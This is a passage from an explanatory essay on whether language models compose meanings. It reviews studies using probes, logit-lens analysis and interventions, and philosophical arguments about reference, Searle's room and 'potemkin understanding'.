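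The program did help explain what the trained networks were doing. Bruns reasoned that a network with flat patterns, but without the rule about prepositions, would choose the noun nearest the verb. Given "A cat on the mat froze", it would answer that the mat froze, an error Li and colleagues had also seen. Bruns looked at simple sentences with a modified agent before the verb, where ten trained networks had got only the agent wrong. In 740 of 765 such errors, they had chosen the nearest noun. This suggests that the networks also relied on flat patterns, but the analysis leaves out formulas with more than one mistake, which were common.

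### Two-step questions

We can also look for the intermediate steps inside a model. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied tasks of the form g(f(x)), which apply a function f to an input x and then a function g to the result. If x is a book, f might give its author and g the author's year of birth. The model had to infer each task from ten solved examples in the prompt.

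Models often failed to combine two steps that they could do separately. Llama 3 3B failed on 20–100% of the questions where it could do each step, depending on the task. Larger models did better, but the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still failed on 39% of such questions in a set of four tasks, and the reasoning model o4-mini failed on 18%. All these models are now old.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see how Llama 3 3B got its right answers. Normally, a model converts only the output of its last layer into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a ranking of tokens at each layer. If the author's name ranks high at an earlier layer than the year of birth does, the model has probably found the author first. They scored the intermediate result, here the author's name, by its best rank at any layer,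 giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on.

In one task, the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, so that "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". The English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers. In another task, the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, and the director's name left no detectable trace, even when the answer was right. Most examples clearly fit one of these two patterns, as 82% scored either at least 0.5 or below 0.1.

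The model's route was only weakly related to its accuracy, accounting for 22% of the variation (r² = 0.22) across the 12 tasks with enough right answers to analyse. In four other models, it accounted for 8% to 45%. The intermediate result also often appeared when the final answer was wrong.

The geometry of the model's word representations predicted the route much better (r² = 0.65). The model represents each word as a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. For some tasks, moving the same distance in the same direction takes most inputs close to their answers. The model tended to go straight to the answer on these tasks, and to compute the intermediate result on the others. This is only a correlation. A missing trace also doesn't prove that the model took the direct route, because the model could represent the director in a form that the logit lens can't detect. A second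 method gave broadly similar results, but the relationship with geometry was weaker (r² = 0.30).

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal states. Yao and Koller used probes to find out why BART fails on the structural cases of COGS. BART has an encoder, which reads the sentence, and a decoder, which writes the output. They tested whether probes could recover from the encoder's states how the words group into phrases and who does what to whom.

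These are the results for modified subjects:

| What the probe read | What the probe trained on | Phrases | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART's states | COGS training data only | 0% | 0% |
| BART's states | The same, plus some withheld sentences | 85% | 82% |
| Random numbers | The same, plus some withheld sentences | 1% | 25% |

The probe could recover most of the structure when it had examples of modified subjects to learn from, so the encoder must represent it. Yao and Koller conclude that the decoder fails to use this information. BART still scored 0% on modified subjects even when they put the correct phrase structure into its input.

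However, they used the pretrained encoder before any training on COGS. BART had almost certainly processed many modified subjects during pretraining. This may be why their result seems to conflict with that of Jabbar and colleagues, whose network had processed only ReCOGS sentences and had difficulty predicting modified subjects. The random-number row also shows that a probe can learn part of the task itself. On nested phrases like "in the bottle on the table", the probe recovered who does what 65% of the time from random numbers, compared with 92% from BART's states.

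Dhar and colleagues probed twelve models' internal representations of adjective–noun phrases and compared the results with the models' answers to questions about such phrases. One of their tests asks whether a sentence entails the same sentence without its adjective. "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't entail "The thief was arrested". Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100 on this test before instruction training and 18 after. Yet probes performed above chance on every model, usually best in the middle layers, and the probes' results changed little with model size or instruction training.

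Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent these phrases compositionally but don't consistently use what they represent. Comparing the models with the probes isn't quite fair, though, because only the probes trained on labelled examples of the task. Some of the high scores may also mean little, because three models scored exactly 78.49 on the test with the runner and the thief, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question.

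A probe can find information that a model never uses. Vegner and colleagues cite a study in which probes recovered properties irrelevant to the model's task. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge they didn't show that the information affects the models' answers. To show that, researchers have to change the models' internal states and see whether the answers change.

### Interventions

Khandelwal and Pavlick did this by copying an internal state from one question into another. Suppose a model is asked for the Spanish opposite of "bogus". We replace one of its states with a state from a question about the German opposite of "philosophical", taken from the point where the word "practical" ranks highest. If the model uses this state as its intermediate result, its answer should shift towards "práctico", the Spanish for "practical". On average, such swaps greatly weakened the original answer and somewhat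 strengthened the one expected from the new intermediate result. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies. In the arithmetic tasks, the swap may have carried over only the other question's final answer, not its intermediate number.

A model can also have a correct intermediate result and be unable to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-step chains. The network learned to answer new chains if the second fact had appeared in a chain during training, but never if that fact had only appeared alone, even though it knew both facts.

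The network had found the intermediate entity by the fifth layer. Zhang and colleagues replaced that layer's representation of the entity with a representation of the same entity from a different fact. Late in training, the network still gave the right answer, so it had come to represent the entity in much the same way whichever fact it came from. The problem was in the upper layers. When a fact appears alone, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only output it, so the upper layers had not been trained to apply that fact to an intermediate result.

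Zhang and colleagues tried training the upper layers on these facts in the form of internal states and, separately, running the input through the same layers twice, so that the weights that handle the first step can also handle the second. Both remedies greatly improved the scores on the chains that had failed. This is a clear example of a network that has systematic representations but fails a systematic test.

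Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, found that a network can also succeed partly for the wrong reasons. They trained Transformers from scratch on sentences where only direct objects had modifiers, and tested them on sentences like "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The networks got 55% of the formulas right. They then switched off some of the weights, and the rest of the network got 91% right.

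Next, they erased all information about phrase boundaries from this smaller network's internal states, and its score fell almost to zero. The score fell much less when they erased only the information about modified indirect objects, although a network that builds a sentence's meaning from its phrases should need that information. They conclude that the network relied partly on another method. One weakness is that they used some of the withheld sentences to decide which weights to switch off, so the 91% isn't purely a result of the original training.

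Interventions can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. In one small model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The selected neurons probably carried some general signal that the model needs, rather than facts about capitals, because their values were nearly the same for every question and replacing them with values from other capital questions made almost no difference. The zeroing result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that these neurons store facts about capitals.

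Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the first step usually made the models prefer the intermediate result, "France", to the right answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, separate groups among the 12 neurons could each cause the switch without the others. The models were small and the questions few, but the results show that finding one group of neurons that changes an answer doesn't mean we have found the only process behind it.

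### Does the process have to be compositional too?

Researchers disagree about what to call a process that gives systematic answers without working the way a grammar does. Kumon and Yanaka count a solution as compositional only if it consistently uses syntactic structure, from the smallest phrases up. Bruns's program would fail this standard, but Bruns calls it "systematic, compositional" because it handles new combinations correctly. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, specialists who answered a 2024 survey were divided over whether tests of behaviour are enough to evaluate compositionality, but agreed that current analyses of representations are insufficient.

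The principle of compositionality doesn't settle which process lies behind a right answer, because Montague's equation doesn't require anyone to work out meanings in a particular order. Two programs that give every sentence the same formula fit the equation equally well, even if they reach it by different processes.

Griffiths and colleagues propose a compromise based on a distinction the vision scientist David Marr drew between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses. A grammar could correctly describe the problem of interpreting English even if brains and neural networks only approximate the solution by other means. This would explain why networks trained on language or computer code behave as if they followed rules. But it does not settle whether a given network approximates the rules or implements them, and Griffiths and colleagues accept that we need a better theory of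 when one system implements another.

"Symbolic" can mean several things. Bruns's program has explicit symbols and rules but builds no trees. Llama 3 has no symbols built into its design, yet it finds the English opposite of a word as a step towards finding the Spanish one. Either could count as compositional under one definition but not another, so it is more informative to say which of these properties a study has found.

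A direct route isn't necessarily a defect either. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model may treat anything it has learned to represent well as a basic unit, and combine units only when it needs to. People may do something similar when they remember "kick the bucket" as a whole. The direct route would then be a problem only if the model had no other way to handle unfamiliar combinations. We might expect models that compute the intermediate steps to generalise better, but Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't test this.

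The process matters most when a model meets sentences that the test didn't cover. Bruns's program stops on most sentences outside the ReCOGS grammar, because they fit none of its patterns. A system that can build "the cake on the table" as a noun phrase could use it anywhere a noun phrase can go, including in kinds of sentence that the test leaves out.

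## From a test score to a claim about understanding

Anyone who treats a high score on a compositional test as evidence that a model understands language relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The test items can be solved reliably only by composing.
2. The model solves them reliably.
3. What it composes are meanings.
4. Composing meanings is enough for understanding, or at least strong evidence of it.

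A model can score well without composing if flat patterns are enough, as Bruns showed for ReCOGS, or if the combinations appeared in its pretraining data. Its score also depends on the notation, and a low score means little if the training data don't determine the right answer. Even if a model passes a test with none of these problems, we need to know whether the things it combines are meanings, and whether combining them amounts to understanding.

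### Two swapped nouns

Compositional semantics takes the meanings of words as given and explains how they combine. A learner could therefore combine meanings perfectly but assign the wrong meanings to words. In the earlier garden, the baby likes the hedgehog, the cat likes the baby, and there is no other liking. A learner called Ada might know English grammar and the meaning of "like", but use "hedgehog" for cats and "cat" for hedgehogs.

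| Sentence | In English | As Ada interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| The baby likes the hedgehog. | true | The baby likes the cat: false |
| The baby likes the cat. | false | The baby likes the hedgehog: true |
| The cat likes the baby. | true | The hedgehog likes the baby: false |
| The hedgehog likes the baby. | false | The cat likes the baby: true |

Ada gets every truth value wrong, though she combines the words correctly. Her language is as compositional as English, and she can interpret any new combination of its words.

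COGS would not reveal the problem. If we ask Ada for the logical form of "The baby liked the hedgehog", she writes `hedgehog` in the same place as everyone else, and she scores 100%. The test doesn't depend on which animals the symbol stands for, or on whether it stands for anything. For a network trained from scratch on COGS, the symbol doesn't stand for anything, so the network's word meanings are closer to empty than to wrong.

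Questions about inference reveal Ada's swap only some of the time. She agrees that if the baby liked the hedgehog, the baby liked an animal, since cats are animals too. The swap shows when she says that hedgehogs have soft fur. But if she had also swapped "soft fur" and "spines", she would say that hedgehogs have spines, like everyone else. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that we can reassign the words of a whole language in this way without changing the truth value of any sentence. To detect such a complete swap, we would have to show Ada some animals and ask her to point to the hedgehog.

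### Bender and Koller's octopus

Unlike Ada, a model trained only on text has never met a cat or a hedgehog. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that such a model has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to get across. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, but the training text contains only the expressions, which Bender and Koller call form.

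Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk with the other, but when she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only answer with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

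A current model would offer plenty of suggestions for using the sticks against the bear. But the web is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages, so this is not quite a counterexample. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict text. Today's leading models have also had other kinds of training, and Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs.

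They also exempt systems trained on semantic parsing, since sentences paired with formulas contain more than the sentences alone. That exemption may not cover COGS, even though it provides such pairs. They deny that meaning could just be a relation between sentences and some "deep syntax", and a COGS formula looks like exactly that if nobody connects it to a situation. The network receives only the formula as a string, without the truth conditions a semanticist could give for it.

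Compositional tests bear on one step of Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They say that people constantly have new things to talk about, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many responses. A learner that can combine familiar parts in new ways doesn't have to, so success on a good test weakens this step, though it doesn't show that the learner knows what "coconut" refers to.

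### What text can reveal about meaning

Text does contain indirect evidence about meaning. For example, programmers write checks like `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which stop the program if the two sides differ. Since they usually write checks that pass, a learner could infer from many of them which expressions have the same value. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how far this could go. They imagined a learner that may ask, as often as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. From the answers, it must build a representation of each expression, so that anyone can use two representations to tell, without asking again, whether the expressions have the same value in any given context.

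They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string that has the same value. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when their values are equal, as with "2+2" and "4".

Without strong transparency, it can be impossible to learn a language's semantics by asking questions like these. One example is a family of languages whose programs check whether a number `n` is less than a fixed limit `M`, which may be infinite. Suppose a learner that doesn't know `M` asks about values of `n` up to 1,000 and finds that `n < M` is true every time. `M` could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the check first fails at `n = 1,001`. However many questions the learner asks before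 it stops, some finite limit fits all the answers.

The result is correct, but it shows less about text than the paper's title suggests. Being able to run these programs wouldn't help a learner, because each one prints only "True" or "False", and finitely many results can't distinguish a very large limit from an infinite one. The same underdetermination affects any learner with finite data. The proof also requires perfect answers in every context and treats meanings as depending only on the surrounding text, never on the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) provides some experimental support for the importance of transparency, reporting that models became much worse at emulating meaning in an artificial logic language when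 the language lacked it.

A more optimistic result concerns entailment. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose such a speaker has just said "The baby liked the hedgehog". "The baby liked an animal" must then be true as well, so the speaker is exactly as likely to say it next as to repeat the first sentence. "The baby liked the cat" is less likely, because it is false in some of the situations where the first sentence is true. With `p` for the probability of a text, `x` entails `y` if and only if

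`p(xy) = p(xx)`

Real speakers don't choose at random, so the paper also considers speakers who try to be informative and brief. For them, `x` entails `y` if and only if

`p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)`

where `$` marks the end of the text. The left side compares going on to say `y` after `x` with stopping there. The right side compares repeating `y` with stopping. The two are equal when `y` is as redundant after `x` as it is after itself. A model that predicted such speakers perfectly would therefore contain all the facts about which sentences entail which.

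Perfect prediction is a demanding standard. Estimating these probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, and ten million times as much for ten-word sentences. A model therefore has to estimate the probabilities of sentences that were not in its training data, which requires the same generalisation that compositional tests measure.

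Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the method on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The models' probabilities predicted entailment better than chance, and generally better in models that predicted text well. But on ordinary sentences, entailed sentences were more likely to come next, whereas the theory says they should be less likely. For sentences with "and" and "or", the direction predicted by the theory worked better. One reason for the mismatch may be that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas by the paper's rough calculation the theory allows at most about one in 22,000.

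The probabilities therefore carry information about entailment, though the theory of why they do needs work. This finding is good evidence against the claim that text contains no usable signal about meaning. But entailments are relations between sentences, and Ada's language has the same pattern of entailments as English if she swaps enough words. So even a perfect record on entailment would not show what the words refer to.

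### Meaning as conceptual role

Meaning may not require reference. In a 2022 reply to the kind of argument Bender and Koller make, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a concept's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. The role of "hedgehog" includes being an animal, having spines and rolling into a ball. A language model could learn these relations from text. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, quotes their remark that many meaningful terms "have no discernible referent at all", and "unicorn" is a clear example.

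On this view, how much meaning a word has for a model depends on the training data. In COGS, "cat" could fill almost any role that "hedgehog" does, so a network trained from scratch learns very little about either word, whereas a pretrained model has learned many differences between them. The view therefore supports the claim that pretrained models compose meanings, but gives little support to the same claim about the small networks used in most of the early tests.

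Conceptual roles may also help settle what words refer to. Søgaard points to studies in which researchers matched the words of two languages without a dictionary, using only the geometry of each language's word representations. If "hedgehog" relates to other words much as the German "Igel" does, the two will line up. Researchers have also aligned text representations with those of image models. A rich enough web of relations may fit the world in only one natural way, even though Putnam's reassignments are always possible in theory. Søgaard calls this kind of matching "weak" referential semantics, because it links words to another representation of the world instead of to the world itself. An observer could use such a match to find out what a model's words stand for, but it is less clear that the match makes the model refer to anything.

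### Reference through a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that reference takes much less than one might expect. If ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the trail is not about Peano. But if Luke, a student, reads that sentence in a short article, which is his only source on Peano, and then texts it, he makes a false statement about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only description Luke has of him fits Gödel.

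Luke differs from the ants because he got the word from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet if they call an elm a beech, they have said something false about the tree. Language models are trained on text made up of words with such histories. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of contact with the world doesn't by itself prevent a model's words from referring. They think the question is whether the model belongs to the speech community, and they leave it open.

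Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that history alone can't determine reference. Every sample of water people have talked about also contained oxygen, so oxygen is as much a part of the history of "water" as H2O is, but the word doesn't refer to oxygen. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work Mandelkern and Linzen build on, held that a person who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but warn against demanding more of models than of small children, who refer to things without being able to explain what a speech community is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that models can't plausibly have the right intentions, while Koch defends the view that models can use names with their usual reference.

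Others think that the right kind of training could connect a model's words to the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between representations and the things they are about, matters here. Søgaard reads them as attributing reference to chatbots trained on human feedback but not to models trained on text alone. He objects that feedback might happen to leave a model's weights unchanged, in which case two identical models would differ in whether their words refer just because of their histories. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, since the ants' trail and Luke's text are also identical, yet only the text refers.

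If reference comes from the speech community, it is easy to say that a model composes meanings, but harder to conclude that it understands. The less a speaker needs for their words to have meaning, the less we learn about the speaker from their ability to combine those words. Ada's word "hedgehog" would refer to hedgehogs after all, because that is what it refers to in her community, but she would have false beliefs about which animals they are. Luke refers to Peano, but nobody would say that he understands much about him.

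### Searle's room and Block's table

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Since a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

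A room like the one in Searle's Chinese room argument could pass any test of compositional generalisation that asks for formulas. The rulebook would contain a grammar and an operation for each rule, and the man inside would apply them to new combinations as reliably as to old ones, so he would really be composing the formulas. Proving that a model works out every sentence from its parts would therefore not refute Searle's argument.

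The most common reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that asking the man proves nothing, because the understanding might belong to a process he carries out without access to it. It is hard to see what evidence would decide between them. Søgaard notes that inferring a lack of understanding from symbol-handling requires a further premise, "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics". He regards this as an empirical claim that may turn out false, so the thought experiment can't establish it.

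Another reply puts the room inside a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man more symbols. But a robot would at least have to match its words to the right things. If its rulebook swapped "hedgehog" and "cat", the robot would keep fetching the wrong animal, a mistake that writing formulas would never expose.

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. After each remark, it finds a stored conversation that starts the same way as the current one and produces the next line, without composing anything. Block argued that this machine could pass for an intelligent person without having any intelligence of its own, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its answers.

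Nobody could build Block's machine. Even with only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, there are 10^50 conversations of 50 turns, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth. Block needed the machine only to be possible, because he was arguing against the view that intelligence is just a capacity to behave in certain ways. But size limits matter for real models, which Søgaard argues are too small to memorise most of their training data and so must predict it some other way. Tests on held-out combinations are also designed so that a lookup table will fail, unless someone has put the answers in it. Block's example is therefore a much weaker objection to a good compositional test than Searle's is.

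Researchers who report successes are often careful about inferring understanding from test scores. Zimmerman and colleagues, whose models followed the rules of invented languages, say they have shown abstraction based on meaning, "not evidence of human-equivalent understanding".

### Potemkin understanding

We usually judge whether a student has understood something by setting an exam, without first settling the questions raised by thought experiments about Chinese rooms and lookup tables. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what justifies this practice and whether the same justification applies to language models.

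They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function `f` that sorts examples and definitions into valid and invalid ones. The correct interpretation is `f*`. There are countless possible wrong ones, but people actually hold only a few. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get it wrong in the same way each time. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set `S` of such questions a keystone:

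`if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*`

A model might misinterpret a concept in a way no person would and still answer everything in `S` correctly. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that an exam made for people is a valid test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

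This condition is stricter than necessary, because a model's misunderstandings can differ from ours as long as none of them lets it pass the exam. Test designers could therefore look for questions that expose the mistakes models typically make. But the basic point still applies to compositional tests. A person who can interpret "The cake on the table burned" can also interpret countless sentences of other kinds. Bruns's program gets nearly all sentences of this kind right but stops on most English sentences outside its grammar.

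To measure the problem, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, they then tested whether it could use them:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
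| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so guessing would give a rate of 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said they didn't rhyme.

Models also judged their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time overall, and o3-mini did no better than average.

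*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by also requiring correct answers to several questions about examples, but this improved later performance only modestly. The post's complaint that there is no human comparison is harder to answer. Mancoridis and colleagues think no one who understood the concept would fail in the ways they describe, but they don't report how often people fail on the same tasks. The post also accuses them of inflating the rates by doubling them. This is reasonable for the first row of the table, but the post also halves the other two rows, although the paper describes doubling only the first.

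The self-grading test also counts mistakes that may have little to do with the concept. In one example, Claude worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This answer was correct, but Claude then graded it as wrong. Many people who know what a cousin is would be confused by the same question.

All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on newer ones, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But the argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, because a single wrong interpretation that passes an exam shows that the exam isn't a perfect test.

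### From failure to a lack of understanding

Understanding something doesn't mean never getting it wrong, so a model's failure on a simple test doesn't prove that it lacks understanding, though people also argue that it does. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, their use of it with limited memory and attention. Someone who loses track of a sentence with three nested clauses may still know every rule it requires.

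When people make mistakes on a test, we almost automatically allow that they may still understand the words in it. In the Personal Relation Task, Evelo and colleagues found that people who had passed the control questions got only 77% right on questions with two relations. Nobody would conclude from this that they don't know what "friend" or "parent" means. If a model had scored 77%, someone would probably have claimed that it doesn't understand family relationships.

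Part of the problem is that researchers often don't test people. Bean and colleagues found a human baseline in only 32.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed. Without one, researchers can easily end up comparing a model's actual answers with those of an ideal person who never makes mistakes.

This allowance can become an excuse, however, because we could blame any failure on performance. We can check for slips in people because slips become rarer with more time or a pencil, and people can often correct them when they look again. We can test a model similarly by letting it work through the steps before it answers, or by asking it to check its work. If its errors disappear, it probably had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. If it confidently makes the same mistake each time, as the Transformers did when they identified the mat as the thing that had frozen, a wrong rule is a better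 explanation.

On this approach, GPT-4o's poem seems to be weaker evidence against understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers, and count it as evidence that the model's grasp of the concept is incoherent. But when a person writes a bad line and then notices that it doesn't rhyme, we take the noticing as a sign that they know what rhyme is. The model may differ from people in degree, since few people who can explain an ABAB scheme would fail at such an easy example. A comparison with people writing under time pressure would help to test this.

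### What each kind of understanding requires of a test

Understanding a sentence can mean being able to draw inferences from it, knowing what it refers to, or being able to act on it. A model could have one of these abilities without the others, and each needs a different kind of test.

Inferential understanding is the easiest to test with text. The inferences have to depend on the words as well as the structure. "The baby liked the hedgehog, so the baby liked an animal" still holds if "cat" replaces "hedgehog", so a better question is whether the baby liked something with spines. The test should combine several such facts in ways new to the model, and rephrase the questions to check that its answers stay the same. Ada would pass only if her swaps were thorough enough to preserve all the inferences, and she would then have full inferential understanding.

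A test of referential understanding has to include something besides words. Bender and Koller suggest showing a system a photograph and asking how many of the dogs in it are jumping. To test composition as well, we could leave every picture of a baby holding a hedgehog out of the training data, then ask the model to pick out such a picture from others showing a baby with a cat, a hedgehog alone and a hedgehog sitting on a baby. Ada would choose the wrong animal. This tests whether a model can identify what words refer to, which Luke cannot do for the name "Peano". If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, no test of this kind can show whether the model's words refer, because that depends on where the words came from. To find out, we would have to examine the model's history and perhaps its intentions.

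A test of practical understanding should have consequences outside the conversation. In SCAN, a model only has to output the names of actions, so it can pass without carrying any of them out. We could instead teach a robot to weigh cats and to recognise hedgehogs, then tell it for the first time to weigh the hedgehog while both animals are in the room. We would mark it on which animal ends up on the scales. The robot might fail only because it can't pick up something with spines, so we would also need to test its grip separately. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of control for any benchmark that requires skills besides the one it is meant to measure.
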